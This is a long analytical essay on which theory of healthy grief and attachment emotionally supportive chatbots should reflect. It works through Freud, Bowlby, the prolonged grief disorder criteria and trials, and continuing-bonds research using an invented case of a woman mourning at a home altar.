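# Whose theory of healthy attachment should emotionally supportive AI encode?

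## Mourning, attachment and the advice chatbots give

Psychologists, psychiatrists and religious traditions disagree about what grief should lead to. For much of the twentieth century, Western therapists taught that a healthy mourner gradually lets go of the dead. Many researchers now think that an ongoing relationship with a dead person is normal and sometimes helpful. In families that practise ancestor veneration (the regular honouring, feeding or consulting of dead relatives), keeping up that relationship is part of belonging to the family. People now talk about their dead to general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, and almost any reply will favour one of these views over another.

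Consider a Vietnamese-Australian woman whose mother died two years ago. Each morning she lights incense at an altar in her home and tells her mother about the day. Her partner says she should have moved on by now. She describes this to a chatbot and asks whether something is wrong with her. The case is invented, and it comes in three versions:

- A (well): she works, sleeps and sees her friends.
- B (impaired): she performs the same rite, but she cannot work, feels that part of herself died with her mother and finds life pointless.
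- C (unwilling): she is well but no longer believes in the rite, and her brother insists that she keep it up.

The rite looks the same from the outside in all three versions. Reassurance suits A. B describes some of the signs clinicians look for in prolonged grief disorder, the diagnosis for persistent, disabling grief, and a chatbot that replied warmly about the value of tradition would miss them. In C, a chatbot that gave the same reply would be siding with her brother. Her first message may not show which version applies, so a chatbot that considers only the rite will get at least one of the three wrong.

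Using a chatbot for emotional support is no longer unusual. In *From Chatbots to Confidants*, Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,641 people from an online panel in the United States and six European countries in November 2025. They found that 28.9% had used chatbots this way, from 20.2% in France to 59.0% in the United Kingdom. Grief was not among the main topics of the messages respondents shared, so the figures indicate roughly how common emotional use is, but not how many mourners use chatbots.

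Ordinary English often uses "bereavement", "grief" and "mourning" interchangeably, but this section distinguishes them. Bereavement is having lost someone to death, grief is the reaction to that loss, and mourning is the customs and practices through which people live with it. The older literature does not separate grief from mourning. A footnote in the English edition of Sigmund Freud's *Mourning and Melancholia* (1917) explains that the German word *Trauer* covers both the feeling and its outward display. The translation uses "mourning" for both, but when Freud writes about the work of mourning, he mostly means grief.

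### Freud and the advice to let go

Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, tried to understand melancholia, roughly what psychiatrists now call severe depression, by comparing it with ordinary grief. He thought of love as an investment of psychic energy, which he called libido, in another person. When that person dies, the energy remains attached to them. The mourner finds out, over and over, that the loved person no longer exists, and has to withdraw the libido from every tie to them.

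Freud thought people resist cutting their tie to the dead. In extreme cases, they turn away from reality and cling to the dead person through hallucination. Normally they give way, but slowly. Each memory and expectation involving the dead person comes up in turn and becomes very intense before the attachment to it loosens. In the meantime, the dead person goes on existing in the mourner's mind. At the end, the ego is "free and uninhibited again". Freud could only conjecture why anyone completes such a painful task. He suggested that the mourner faces the question of whether to share the dead person's fate, and cuts the tie because of the satisfactions of being alive.

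Freud was describing a process he expected to happen by itself. He said that it never occurs to us to regard mourning as an illness, and that interfering with it is useless or even harmful. He also warned at the outset that his cases were few, dropped any claim to general validity, and admitted he could not explain why the process hurts so much.

The altar case calls one premise of the argument into question. Freud assumed that the dead person has ceased to exist and that the mourner's task is to come to accept this. The woman at the altar may know that her mother died but not believe that her mother has ceased to exist or left the family. In her view, her beliefs already match reality, so she doesn't need mourning to correct them.

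Later clinicians turned Freud's description into a goal. According to the psychologists Wortman and Boerner, in *Beyond the Myths of Coping with Loss*, his account dominated writing on bereavement for most of a century. Therapists made giving up the tie to the dead a major aim of treatment, and took a failure to give it up as a sign that someone needed treatment. Wortman and her collaborators had gone through the main theories of grief, books for clinicians, and books by and for bereaved people, and had drawn out five assumptions that kept recurring:

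- a bereaved person will show intense distress, and its absence signals a problem;
- positive emotions will be missing, or will be a cover for distress;
- the bereaved have to confront their feelings and "work through" them;
- they have to break down their attachment to the dead person;
- within a year or two they will recover and function as before.

They had expected research to support these, but found little evidence for any of them. The partner in the altar case, who thinks two years is long enough, is repeating the last two, which he could have picked up without reading Freud. Stage models of grief spread in a similar way. Elisabeth Kübler-Ross built her five stages (denial, anger, bargaining, depression, acceptance) to describe people facing their own deaths, but medical, nursing and social work schools, newspapers and magazines passed stage models on as an account of bereavement.

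Stroebe, Gergen and colleagues argued in *Broken Hearts Or Broken Bonds* (1992) that the emphasis on breaking bonds with the dead and returning to an independent life is largely a product of a modernist worldview. Under the nineteenth-century romantic outlook, breaking such a bond would have destroyed the survivor's identity and the meaning of her life. Advice that arose in one culture can still be right, but a therapist or developer can't treat letting go as the neutral default from which other cultures depart.

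What Freud wrote about his own losses is hard to reconcile with the theory. His daughter Sophie died of Spanish flu in Hamburg in 1920 while he and his wife were in Vienna. Freud Museum London's online exhibition *Letters from Sigmund Freud, 1920* describes how closed borders left them with only letters for news. Sophie's youngest son died of tuberculosis three years later. When the Swiss psychiatrist Ludwig Binswanger lost a son in April 1929, Freud wrote to him with Sophie in mind too. The acute state of mourning would subside, he wrote, but "we shall remain inconsolable and will never find a substitute" (Freud, 1929, *Letter from Sigmund Freud to Ludwig Binswanger, April 11, 1929*). Even if something filled the gap completely, he added, it would still be something else. He thought this was how it should be, because it was the only way to keep alive a love one does not want to give up.

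In 1917 Freud held that after the loss of a loved person, the libido normally moves on to someone new. But in 1929 he told a grieving friend that no replacement would come and that the friend should not wish for one. He wrote this in a letter of condolence, which is weak evidence that he had revised his theory.

### Bowlby on attachment and loss

Attachment theory began with small children. John Bowlby, a British psychiatrist and psychoanalyst, was dissatisfied with the standard explanation that infants love their mothers because mothers feed them. If that were right, a child of one or two should take readily to anybody with food, and children plainly don't. In *The Role of Attachment in Personality Development and Psychopathology*, Bowlby recalls finding an alternative in studies of animals. Konrad Lorenz had shown that goslings, which feed themselves, still form a strong bond with one mother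 figure. Harry Harlow later found that infant rhesus monkeys preferred a soft dummy mother that gave no food to a hard one that did.

Bowlby defined attachment behaviour as anything a person does to get or stay close to a particular individual whom they see as better able to cope with the world. Its biological function is protection. It is most obvious when someone is frightened, tired or ill, and it subsides when they are comforted. At other times it is less noticeable, but knowing that the other person is available and responsive gives a lasting feeling of security. Bowlby held that attachment behaviour continues throughout life, so an adult's tie to her mother is not a childish leftover.

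Separation shows the attachment system at work. Bowlby's colleague James Robertson observed and filmed children between about one and three who had gone into hospitals or residential nurseries without their mothers. At first they protested by crying, shaking their cots and looking eagerly toward any sound that might be their mother. After some days they became quiet and withdrawn. They still longed for her in a muted way, though adults had tended to think they had forgotten. One two-year-old in hospital kept asking to see a steam-roller that had just left the road outside, and among these requests she asked for her mummy.

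Bowlby saw the same pattern in bereaved adults. According to Wortman and Boerner, he described numbness, then yearning and searching mixed with anger, then despair as the search fails, and finally a reorganisation in which the person accepts the loss and returns to earlier interests. They add that later research has given little support to fixed stages, and that few people go through them in the expected order.

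People also differ in how confident they are that help will come. Mary Ainsworth, who worked with Bowlby, studied these differences by watching how infants behaved when their mothers briefly left and came back. Securely attached children seek comfort and soon calm down. Insecurely attached children may be anxious, clinging and hard to console, or avoidant, turning away from the person who could help. Bowlby expected these histories to affect grief. A child who is often separated from her parents may become an anxious, highly dependent adult, and may grieve intensely and for a long time when a partner dies. *Bereaved Individuals Attempts to Explain Their Unexplainable Experiences*, a paper on how mourners interpret signs of the dead, reports that avoidant people tend to keep weaker bonds with the dead, having relied on them less for security when they were alive. So a weak bond is not necessarily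 healthy. "Secure" describes how someone relates to the people she depends on, and it doesn't settle whether she should keep talking to one of them after a death.

Bowlby disagreed with the letting-go view on three points. First, Freud treated mourning as work that ends in withdrawal from the dead person, but Bowlby thought that crying, searching and anger serve to bring about reunion. They usually succeed because most absent people can come back, but the same behaviour also starts after a death, when reunion is impossible. Second, he objected to the idea that a healthy person gets over a loss fairly quickly and completely, which he considered a bias in the older literature. Third, he held in his later writing that sensing the dead person's presence, or talking with them, can give a mourner an important sense of continuity and help her adjust.

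Bowlby did keep part of the older picture. He thought a mourner has to accept that the loss is permanent, and he counted persistent disbelief in this among the disordered forms of grief. Stroebe and her co-authors had presented his theory as suiting the modernist emphasis on breaking bonds. A critic named Peskin objected, and Stroebe, Gergen and colleagues (1993), in *Hearts And Bonds*, replied that their reading was accurate and Peskin's idiosyncratic. Much of the disagreement seems to come from confusing the search for the dead person with the relationship to them. Bowlby thought a mourner must eventually give up the search, but he did not think she must give up the relationship.

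Attachment theory therefore allows two readings of the woman's morning conversation. *Behavioral interactions and emotional engagement with loss-related objects in bereavement*, a paper on what mourners do with belongings of the dead, lists speaking to the dead person among the signs of an initial search for their physical presence. According to the paper on signs of the dead, such a bond can also continue to provide the safety the dead person once gave, as long as the mourner has accepted that the loss is permanent and the experiences don't make her anxious. Both are statements of theory, and a chatbot can't use them to determine which reading fits a given user. They do suggest that a chatbot would learn more by asking the woman what the conversation is like for her than by counting how often it happens.

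### How a model comes to encode a theory of grief

A model encodes a theory of grief if its replies to mourners consistently fit that theory. A model that regularly steers people in A's position toward "closure" encodes the letting-go view, even if nobody at the company chose that view or discussed it.

The pattern starts with the text from which the model first learns to predict words. That text very probably includes much of the self-help and clinical writing in which Wortman and Boerner found their five assumptions, and much that contradicts it. Developers then train the model further to narrow the range of its replies. Each step can introduce a theory of healthy attachment.

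One step is the written specification, in which a developer sets out how the model should behave. Staff use it to write training material and to instruct the people or programs that judge replies. Even a neutral-sounding instruction such as "support healthy coping" leaves whoever applies it to decide whether an altar is healthy coping.

Developers also train models on example conversations, which makes replies like the examples more likely. If every example about a death ends by recommending a counsellor, the model will tend to recommend one to A, who doesn't need one.

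Raters' preferences influence the chatbot less directly. Raters see two replies to the same message and pick the better one, and the developer fits a reward model, a program that gives each reply a score *r*, to their choices. The usual formula for the probability that a rater prefers reply 1 to reply 2 is 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). If 70% of raters prefer a reply that gently encourages the woman to move on, and 30% prefer one that treats the rite as ordinary, the fitted scores differ by about 0.85. Further training pushes the chatbot toward high-scoring replies, with a penalty, weighted by a number β, for departing from its original behaviour. If the two replies were equally likely at first and β is 0.2, the favoured reply ends up about 69 times as likely as the other. This β is only an illustration, but whenever the penalty is small, a moderate majority among raters becomes a near-uniform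 answer for every mourner, including those who share the minority's view.

Automatic graders replace many of those human judgements with scores from another model, based on a written list of criteria. A reply that urges A to accept a death she accepted long ago will score well on a criterion such as "encourages acceptance of the loss". The grader also learned from much the same text as the model it grades, so it may miss an assumption they share.

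### Attachment to the dead and attachment to the chatbot

The word "attachment" now covers two worries about the woman in the altar case. One is about her bond with her mother, and the other is that she might come to depend on the chatbot for comfort she would otherwise seek from her partner or friends. Either can occur without the other, since someone can have a strong bond with a dead parent and use a chatbot only once.

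Bowlby's definition gives some reason to take the second worry seriously. Security depends on knowing that the other party is available, and the chatbot users surveyed by Amat-Lefort and colleagues rated round-the-clock availability highest among the benefits, at 4.26 out of 5. The definition also requires that the person see the other party as better able to cope with the world, and it is less clear that users see chatbots this way. Evidence that heavy reliance on chatbots harms people would still not show whether lighting incense and talking to one's mother each morning is harmful.

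Training could still blur the difference between a user's bond with the dead and her dependence on the model. Developers have good reason to train a model not to foster dependence on itself. But if the model learns from its training examples that strong ties to anyone who can't be physically present are suspect, it may also begin to discourage mourners from keeping an altar. Conversely, a model trained to support lasting bonds with the dead might also support a user's growing reliance on the model. The two attachments are hardest to separate with a griefbot, a chatbot made to speak as a particular dead person, because a user talking to a griefbot of her mother maintains both ties in the same conversation.

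## The clinical view: when grief counts as a disorder

Psychiatrists diagnose prolonged grief disorder (PGD) based on how long intense grief has lasted, how severe it is and how much it has disrupted the person's life. Keeping up a bond with a dead parent is not itself a diagnosis. Two manuals define PGD: the current edition of the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM-5-TR) and the current revision of the World Health Organization's *International Classification of Diseases* (ICD-11).

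### The case for a diagnosis

*Prolonged Grief Disorder*, a Psychiatric News special report co-written by Holly Prigerson of Weill Cornell Medicine, opens with Casey, a 57-year-old woman whose son died of an accidental overdose more than four years ago. She gets to work but otherwise sees nobody, and she avoids anything that reminds her of him. She often thinks she should have died in his place, and only her religious beliefs stop her from attempting suicide. She can't understand why her grief doesn't lessen.

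Prigerson and Katherine Shear, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, are among the diagnosis's leading advocates. They argue that people like Casey are a small minority of the bereaved, that their condition differs from depression and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and that a treatment designed for it works. They think that without the diagnosis, doctors will tell these people that time heals, or treat them for something else.

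According to *Prolonged Grief Disorder*, a clinical review in the journal *Focus*, studies that followed bereaved people for up to three years found that between 26% and 45% had little grief throughout. Others began with moderate or high levels and improved, often without treatment. Around 7–10% began with high levels that persisted, and the diagnosis is mainly for this minority. The American Psychiatric Association's *Prolonged Grief Disorder* page puts the share of bereaved adults affected at 4–15%. The disorder is associated with suicidal thoughts and behaviour even after researchers control for depression and PTSD. In treatment studies, between 20% and more than half of patients report suicidal thoughts, though people who seek treatment are probably worse off than those who don't.

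The boundary with depression is less clear. Depression tends to dull interest in everything, while in PGD the pain centres on one person. A widower with PGD may drop the friends he shared with his wife because they remind him that she is dead. In PTSD the main emotion is fear, but in PGD it is yearning, and *Mental, behavioral and neurodevelopmental disorders in the ICD-11* notes that the memories are often good. Many patients have more than one of these conditions. In a sample of 206 people with PGD that the *Focus* review cites, 55% also had major depression and 48% had PTSD. This overlap doesn't refute the advocates, since a person can have two disorders at once, but it does mean that symptoms alone often won't separate the conditions. Better evidence comes from trials in which grief and depression responded to different treatments.

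### How complicated grief became PGD

The previous diagnostic manuals, DSM-IV and ICD-10, had no separate disorder for grief. Clinicians using ICD-10 diagnosed severe cases as adjustment disorders, and sometimes mistook them for depression. In 1993, Mardi Horowitz and colleagues proposed the first criteria for what they called pathological grief, and later complicated grief. Researchers then measured the condition with the Inventory of Complicated Grief, a 19-item questionnaire scored from 0 to 76.

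Prigerson, Horowitz and colleagues (2009), in *Prolonged Grief Disorder*, tested criteria for prolonged grief disorder (PGD) and proposed them for both DSM-5 and ICD-11. Shear's group proposed criteria for complicated grief, and Andreas Maercker's group proposed a third set. The three sets differed more than they agreed, according to Gelmez, Licht-Handler and colleagues in *Prolonged grief disorder in end-of-life care*. The American Psychiatric Association adopted none of them outright, and in 2013 it listed "persistent complex bereavement disorder" in DSM-5 as a condition for further study. ICD-11 included PGD in 2018, and DSM-5-TR added it in March 2022 after a two-year review with public comment.

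Much of the treatment research concerns people whom clinicians selected under an older name for the disorder, but the mismatch seems modest. In *The efficacy of complicated grief therapy for DSM-5-TR prolonged grief disorder*, Mauro, Tumasian and colleagues (2022) found that among 230 participants in a complicated grief trial who had been bereaved for at least a year, 84% met the new DSM-5-TR criteria.

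### The two sets of criteria

Gouveia (2024) reprints both definitions in *On the concept, taxonomy, and transculturality of disordered grief*. The table quotes the cultural clause and paraphrases the rest.

| | DSM-5-TR | ICD-11 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time since the death | At least 12 months (6 for children and adolescents) | More than 6 months, and longer where the person's culture or religion expects longer grieving |
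| Core symptoms | Intense yearning, or preoccupation with thoughts or memories of the dead person, or both. Present most days since the death and nearly every day in the last month | Longing for the dead person or persistent preoccupation with them. The response has to be persistent and pervasive |
| Additional symptoms | At least three of eight, nearly every day in the last month: disrupted identity, such as feeling that part of oneself has died; marked disbelief about the death; avoiding reminders of it; intense emotional pain; difficulty returning to relationships and activities; numbness; finding life meaningless; intense loneliness | Intense emotional pain. Examples include sadness, guilt, anger, denial, trouble accepting the death, a sense of having lost part of oneself, and numbness. No set number |
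| Effect on the person's life | Clinically significant distress or impairment | Significant impairment |
| Cultural clause | Duration and severity "clearly exceed expected social, cultural, or religious norms for the individual's culture and context" | The response "clearly exceeds expected social, cultural, or religious norms for the individual's culture and context" |
| Other explanations | Another mental disorder, a substance or a medical condition does not explain the symptoms better | Not part of the definition |

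The cultural clause is almost the same in ICD-11 and DSM-5-TR. Under ICD-11, grief lasting longer than six months is normal, and gets no diagnosis, if it falls within the period that the person's culture and religion expect. DSM-5-TR says only that the length of healthy grief may vary between people and cultures. Neither definition explains how a clinician should find out the norm, or whose norm counts when a family disagrees.

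*Prolonged grief disorder for ICD-11* describes a WHO field study that is part of the reason the ICD-11's six-month minimum was left flexible. Clinicians read short case descriptions, and some diagnosed prolonged grief disorder in a case that the researchers had written as normal grief, less than six months after the death. According to the same paper, nobody had yet validated the best point at which to separate the disorder from normal grief. The twelve-month minimum in DSM-5-TR is more cautious, but it is also a judgement about where to draw a line through a gradual change.

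*Bereavement issues and prolonged grief disorder* describes the overlap between the two symptom lists as only moderate, but they may still pick out much the same people. Gelmez and colleagues report a study of the German population in which 4.2% of bereaved people probably had PGD under ICD-11 and 3.3% under DSM-5-TR, with high agreement between the two. One survey gives some support to the looser ICD-11 list, though not enough to choose between the manuals. Eisma and Schmitt (2024), in *ICD-11 and DSM-5-TR prolonged grief symptoms and quality of life*, surveyed bereaved adults twice, six months apart. Both sets of symptoms were associated with a lower quality of life at the time, but only the ICD-11 symptoms predicted it six months later.

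### The criteria applied to the altar case

The woman's mother died two years ago, so all three versions of the altar case meet the DSM-5-TR time requirement.

The diagnosis also requires at least one core symptom, either intense yearning for the person who died or preoccupation with thoughts of them. A (well) speaks to her mother every morning and then gets on with her day, and nothing she has said suggests either symptom. The same is true of C (unwilling), who would rather give up the rite. B (impaired) hasn't mentioned either symptom, so a clinician would have to ask about both rather than assume from her state that she longs for her mother.

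None of the eight additional symptoms appears in what A or C says. B reports two of them: she feels that part of herself died, and she finds life pointless. She needs a third. Being unable to work could count as difficulty returning to activities, provided that it began with the death and has no other cause. She has said nothing yet about the remaining five, so a clinician would ask:

- whether she can believe that her mother is dead;
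- whether she avoids reminders of the death;
- whether she feels intense anger, bitterness or sorrow about it;
- whether she has gone numb;
- whether she is intensely lonely.

B clearly meets the requirement of distress or impairment, and A doesn't. C may be upset, but the manual requires that the symptoms of grief cause the distress, and hers comes from the quarrel with her brother.

Under the cultural clause, a clinician compares the length and severity of B's grief with what people around her expect. If her family expects a daily offering, the offering is ordinary, but that doesn't mean they expect her to still be unable to work after two years. The clause doesn't apply to C, whose brother wants more mourning, because it covers only grief that exceeds a norm, and neither manual classifies mourning less than a relative wants as a disorder.

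B's inability to work and her sense of pointlessness could also come from depression, so a clinician would want to know whether she has lost interest in everything or mainly in a life without her mother.

Based on what they have said, A and C don't meet the criteria, but B might. The ICD-11 criteria are less strict because they don't require a set number of additional symptoms, but B would still need to show longing or preoccupation.

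The altar hardly comes into any of this. No item in either manual names a continuing relationship with the dead as a symptom. Some items could still catch one if a clinician, or a chatbot matching her message against a list, read them carelessly:

- *Preoccupation.* The woman thinks about her mother nearly every day, and "nearly every day" is the frequency DSM-5-TR requires. But the thoughts also have to be clinically significant, and a few minutes at an altar before work are not. Asking whether the memories are pleasant won't settle the matter, because they often are in PGD too.
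- *Yearning.* Telling her mother about the day might sound like longing to have her back. It could be, or it could be the part of the day when she misses her least.
- *Disbelief.* Talking to a dead person can look like a refusal to accept the death. Yet the woman lights incense at this altar because her mother has died. Laying a place at dinner and expecting her mother to walk in would be different. The Psychiatric News report gives mistaking strangers for the dead person as an example of searching for evidence that they are still alive.

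### Shear's treatment

Shear and her colleagues developed a therapy for complicated grief, now called prolonged grief disorder (PGD) therapy, after noticing that treatments for depression did not seem to help. It is based on the idea that people normally adapt to a loss without help, and that in PGD something has got in the way, such as avoidance, self-blame or going over how the death might have been prevented. The therapist tries to remove the obstacle rather than directly reduce the intensity of the grief. The treatment takes 16 sessions over four or five months. The Center for Prolonged Grief's *Practice-Focused Training in Prolonged Grief Disorder Therapy* (2022) explains how it works.

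The client begins by keeping a diary of how strong her grief is, and learns what to expect from it. She also picks goals and enjoyable activities for her future. In the third session she brings someone close to her, so the therapist can explain the treatment and talk about how friends and family might help.

Starting in the fourth session, she tells the story of the death. She closes her eyes, pictures the moment she learned of it and describes what happened from there for about ten minutes. The therapist records her and occasionally asks her to rate her distress with a number, but offers no comfort while she speaks. They discuss what she noticed for another ten minutes, and then she deliberately sets the story aside and plans something pleasant for later that day. She listens to the recording at home every day and repeats the exercise over three to six sessions. Her distress usually falls,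 and the story becomes more coherent.

From the fifth session she also works through a list of things she has been avoiding, starting with moderately hard ones. Examples from the training include visiting the cemetery, using the dead person's shower and cooking food they used to make.

The last theme is memory. Once the client has made progress in accepting the death, she answers questions about what she loved in the dead person and, later, what annoyed her. She then closes her eyes and imagines that she is with the person shortly after they died and that they can hear her. She tells or asks them whatever she likes, then answers in their place. The imagined conversation lasts 10 to 15 minutes, and she and the therapist discuss it afterwards.

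The exercise is much like what the woman in the altar case does before breakfast. The Center teaches therapists that death changes a relationship without ending it, and that the relationship can still give comfort and hope. Clinicians elsewhere use similar methods. The American Psychiatric Association says that online treatments in which mourners write virtual notes to the dead person reduce symptoms. Whatever therapists taught following Freud, the best-tested treatment for grief disorder does not require patients to break their bond with the dead person.

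The treatment does come with a theory of the bond, which the Center explains as memory. It says that the brain keeps a "working model" of a loved person, and that the client feels more connected once that model includes the death. In the treatment, the client *imagines* that the dead person hears her. The woman at the altar may believe that her mother really does. No step in the treatment requires her to give up that belief, and a therapist who thought "accepting the finality of the loss" required it would be adding his own requirement.

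### What the trials found

Shear's group has run three randomised trials. The first, published in 2005, assigned 95 adults either to the grief therapy or to interpersonal psychotherapy, an established treatment for depression. Independent evaluators rated 51% of the grief therapy group as much or very much improved, against 28% of the others.

The second trial made the same comparison in 151 people aged 50 and over (Psychiatric News, 2014). The response rate was more than twice as high with grief therapy. According to the Center for Prolonged Grief's *Publications* page, the therapy was better for grief but not for depression.

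For the third, *Optimizing Treatment of Complicated Grief* (Shear, Reynolds and colleagues, 2016) divided 395 adults into four groups, which received either the antidepressant citalopram or a placebo, with or without the grief therapy. Citalopram did no better than placebo against grief, but it did reduce depressive symptoms among people who were also having the therapy. This is probably the best evidence that PGD is more than depression after a death, because the drug helped with depressive symptoms but not with grief in the same patients. Mauro and colleagues give the response rates as 82.9% with the therapy and 63.4% without it. Among the 194 participants who met the DSM-5-TR criteria, the rates were 88.2% and 60.9%.

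Across all 641 participants, the Psychiatric News report gives a response rate of 71% for the grief therapy and 44% for depression treatments, or about 27 more people helped in every hundred. That is a large benefit, but in the biggest trial most people improved without the therapy, and its developers ran all three studies. In the reanalysis, 81% of patients were white and 90% had been to college, so we can learn little from the trials about how the therapy suits someone whose mourning centres on an altar.

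Other groups have found similar but smaller effects. A meta-analysis of five studies in the *Focus* review found that treatment reduced grief symptoms by about half a standard deviation. Programmes meant to prevent PGD had no effect, which is one reason not to send every mourner to a counsellor.

### The objection that the diagnosis turns sorrow into illness

Critics say that psychiatry has made a disease out of love. In Gouveia's summary, they object that the diagnosis takes away some of the survivor's dignity and implies that she should get over her loss faster, and that some bereaved people find the label stigmatising or insulting. Gouveia draws a more careful version of the criticism from Allan Horwitz and Jerome Wakefield. Sadness after a loss appears in infants and in other primates, which suggests that it is part of human nature. If so, the pain of grief is not a sign that something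 has gone wrong. Culture also affects how long and how strongly people grieve, so there may be no single biological threshold at which grief becomes a disorder.

The diagnosis's supporters accept much of this about ordinary grief. The *Focus* review says that grief which flares up around anniversaries, without serious distress or disruption, is not pathological and needs no treatment. Supporters disagree with the critics about people like Casey. The Psychiatric News report argues that stigma is less of a danger to them than years of suffering, isolation, poor health and suicide if nobody recognises the condition. A diagnosis also helps people get care because American clinicians can bill insurers for treating it, as the Atlanta Journal-Constitution noted. When Prigerson and colleagues asked bereaved people how they would feel about being diagnosed, more than 90% of those who met the criteria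 said they would be relieved to know they had a recognisable condition. That is a fair answer to the concern about stigma for people who are severely affected, but it doesn't show much about how someone like A would feel if a clinician diagnosed her by mistake.

The success of the therapy doesn't settle the argument either. Couples therapy can help people in unhappy marriages, but nobody concludes from this that an unhappy marriage is a mental disorder. The supporters' reply therefore depends mostly on severity and impairment, which makes it strong for Casey and B but weaker near the diagnostic threshold. The Psychiatric News report describes impairment as part of the DSM-5-TR criteria, but the manual also accepts distress without impairment. A man who works, sees his friends and still aches for his wife every day 13 months after her death could qualify for the diagnosis if he also had three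 of the additional symptoms, unless a clinician judged his grief to be within the norms of his culture. Under ICD-11 he probably wouldn't qualify, because he is not impaired.

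## The continuing-bonds view: keeping a relationship with the dead

Many of the therapists who followed Freud saw an ongoing relationship with a dead person as a symptom. Research on bereaved people who were coping did a lot to change that view. *Continuing Bonds in Bereavement* (Klass and Steffen) reports that several researchers in the 1980s found that people who seemed well adjusted had not cut their ties to the dead. Many said the relationship helped them cope. *Continuing Bonds* (Klass, Silverman and Nickman, 1996) brought this work together, with contributions from 22 authors. A continuing bond, in the book's sense, is an ongoing relationship that a living person keeps with someone who has died, inwardly or through actions.

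### What researchers saw in bereaved people

Some of the early evidence came from Silverman, Nickman and Worden (1992), whose *Detachment Revisited* studied a community sample of children in the year after a parent's death. The children had formed an inner picture of the dead parent and carried on a changed relationship with it. This appeared to help them cope with the loss and the other changes in their lives. The community sample matters because a therapist who meets only struggling mourners cannot see whether those who are coping well also keep such bonds.

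Starting in 1979, Dennis Klass, a psychologist of religion who had worked with Kübler-Ross, spent years with a self-help group for bereaved parents. Steffen and Klass (2018), in *Culture, contexts and connections*, describe how he tried various theories on what the parents told him, discarded the conventional ones, and found he could make better sense of their accounts through Japanese ancestor rituals. A child's death upsets parents' basic assumptions about how the world works and how much power they have in it. *The Inner Representation of the Dead Child and the World Views* describes parents repairing or rebuilding those assumptions while continuing to interact inwardly with the child. Many parents reject the idea of recovery altogether. Christ, Bonanno and colleagues (2003), in *When Children Die*, report that parents often say of their grief, "It gets different, it doesn't get better",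 and that the word "closure" can deeply offend them.

Clinicians used to take a widow's dating or remarriage as evidence that she was over her grief. Klass and his co-authors thought they were wrong, since a woman can love a new partner and still keep her dead husband in her life. Their 1996 book has a chapter on the images widowed people keep of a spouse and their sense that the spouse is present. Rubin (2024), in *Continuing Bonds in Marriage, Death and Divorce*, extends the idea to divorced people, who also still have some kind of relationship with a former spouse.

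Most of this research is qualitative, and parents who join a self-help group are probably more eager than most bereaved parents to keep talking about their child, so it can't show how common continuing bonds are. But a modest number of people who are doing well and haven't let go is enough to refute the theory that healthy mourners always let go.

### What they rejected and what they proposed

Silverman and Klass (1996), in their introduction to *Continuing Bonds*, quote a 1957 book by Jackson that was popular with clinicians for many years. Jackson regarded attempts to keep up ties with the dead as regression, which "must be actively opposed". Some therapists took forceful steps to break such ties. In 1968 Volkan and Showalter reported treating a 16-year-old girl whose mother had killed herself. To hasten the girl's return to reality, they spoke to her about her mother as an inanimate object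 made of decaying skin, muscle and bone, a technique they conceded was "somewhat harsh".

Silverman and Klass objected that this theory had survived for decades despite contradictory observations. Clinicians kept noticing that mourners held on to the dead, but under the theory they could only count this as failure. Klass and Steffen illustrate the older attitude to the dead with "Footsteps of Angels", a nineteenth-century poem in which Longfellow describes his dead wife taking the empty chair beside him and laying her hand in his. The poem was popular enough that publishers reprinted it several times, but a mid-twentieth-century therapist would have diagnosed Longfellow with incomplete grieving.

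They proposed that the relationship changes and continues, rather than ending in detachment. A mourner can accept that someone has died and still consult them, argue with them or try to live up to them. Klass and Steffen add that a bond is more than an idea or a feeling, because the dead can remain important members of a family. They also quote the sociologist Tony Walter, who thought the purpose of grief was to build a "durable biography" of the dead person that the living can carry with them. People do this mainly by talking to others who knew the person.

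Bonds take many forms, and one mourner may have several at once:

- *Memory.* A woman tells her children stories about the grandmother they never met.
- *Inner conversation.* A widower asks his wife, in his head, what to do about their son.
- *Keepsakes.* Parents keep the few things that belonged to a baby who died. One study of such objects in Norway has the title *That Is What We Have Left of Her*.
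- *Taking on the dead person's values.* A man who used to find his father's patience irritating tries to be patient with his own staff.
- *Sensing a presence.* A mother feels that her dead son is in the room, or hears his voice.
- *Ritual.* A family visits a grave on the anniversary of the death, or makes an offering at an altar.

The woman in the altar case combines ritual with conversation. She hasn't said whether she senses her mother there.

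### Internalised and externalised bonds

Nigel Field and his colleagues developed a questionnaire, the Continuing Bonds Scale, that divides bonds into two kinds. *Still With Me?* (Hopf, Eckstein and colleagues, 2022) presents a German translation and explains the reasoning behind the scale. Ten of the 16 items measure internalised bonds, in which the dead person serves as a role model or a source of comfort in the mourner's mind. The other six measure externalised bonds, meaning illusions and hallucinations of the dead person. One of these six reads, "I imagined that the deceased might suddenly appear as though still alive."

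Some researchers expected only externalised bonds to signal trouble. They reasoned that if a man hears footsteps on the stairs and takes them for his wife's, part of him has not registered that she is dead, and he is still searching for her in Bowlby's sense. Asking himself what she would have advised does not imply this, and might help him build the loss into his life. Field, Gao and Paderna (2005), in *Continuing Bonds in Bereavement*, used attachment theory to describe the normal course of a bond and then judged particular bonds by how far they departed from it. On that approach, the footsteps might be little cause for concern in the first month but more after five years.

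The prediction is plausible for the man on the stairs, but much less so for someone who believes the dead stay near their families. If the woman at the altar says her mother is with her when she lights the incense, a rater could easily score this as an externalised bond, even though the woman hasn't mistaken her mother for a living person.

Even among people with no such tradition, these experiences vary a good deal. Mäkikomsi, Terkamo-Moisio and colleagues (2021), in *Consequences of Unexplained Experiences in the Context of Bereavement*, analysed 408 accounts from 181 bereaved people and found that some experiences improved people's wellbeing and others made it worse. They warn that professionals who don't know about such experiences may treat them as signs of illness when nothing else suggests illness. In Hopf's own sample of 364 Germans, the two kinds of bond did not divide cleanly into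 good and bad either, since both correlated with symptoms of complicated grief and with personal growth.

### Two theories that give the bond a limited place

Margaret Stroebe and Henk Schut of Utrecht University proposed the dual-process model in 1999. They objected that theories of "grief work" were vague, had little evidence behind them and gave too little weight to how mourners move in and out of grief. In *Overload*, Stroebe and Schut (2016) summarise the model as two sets of demands created by a death. Loss orientation, where the bond with the dead mainly belongs, means attending to the loss itself by reminiscing, trying to accept the death or visiting the grave to be close to the person. Restoration orientation means dealing with what the death has changed, for example by finding a job after the main earner dies or bringing up children alone.

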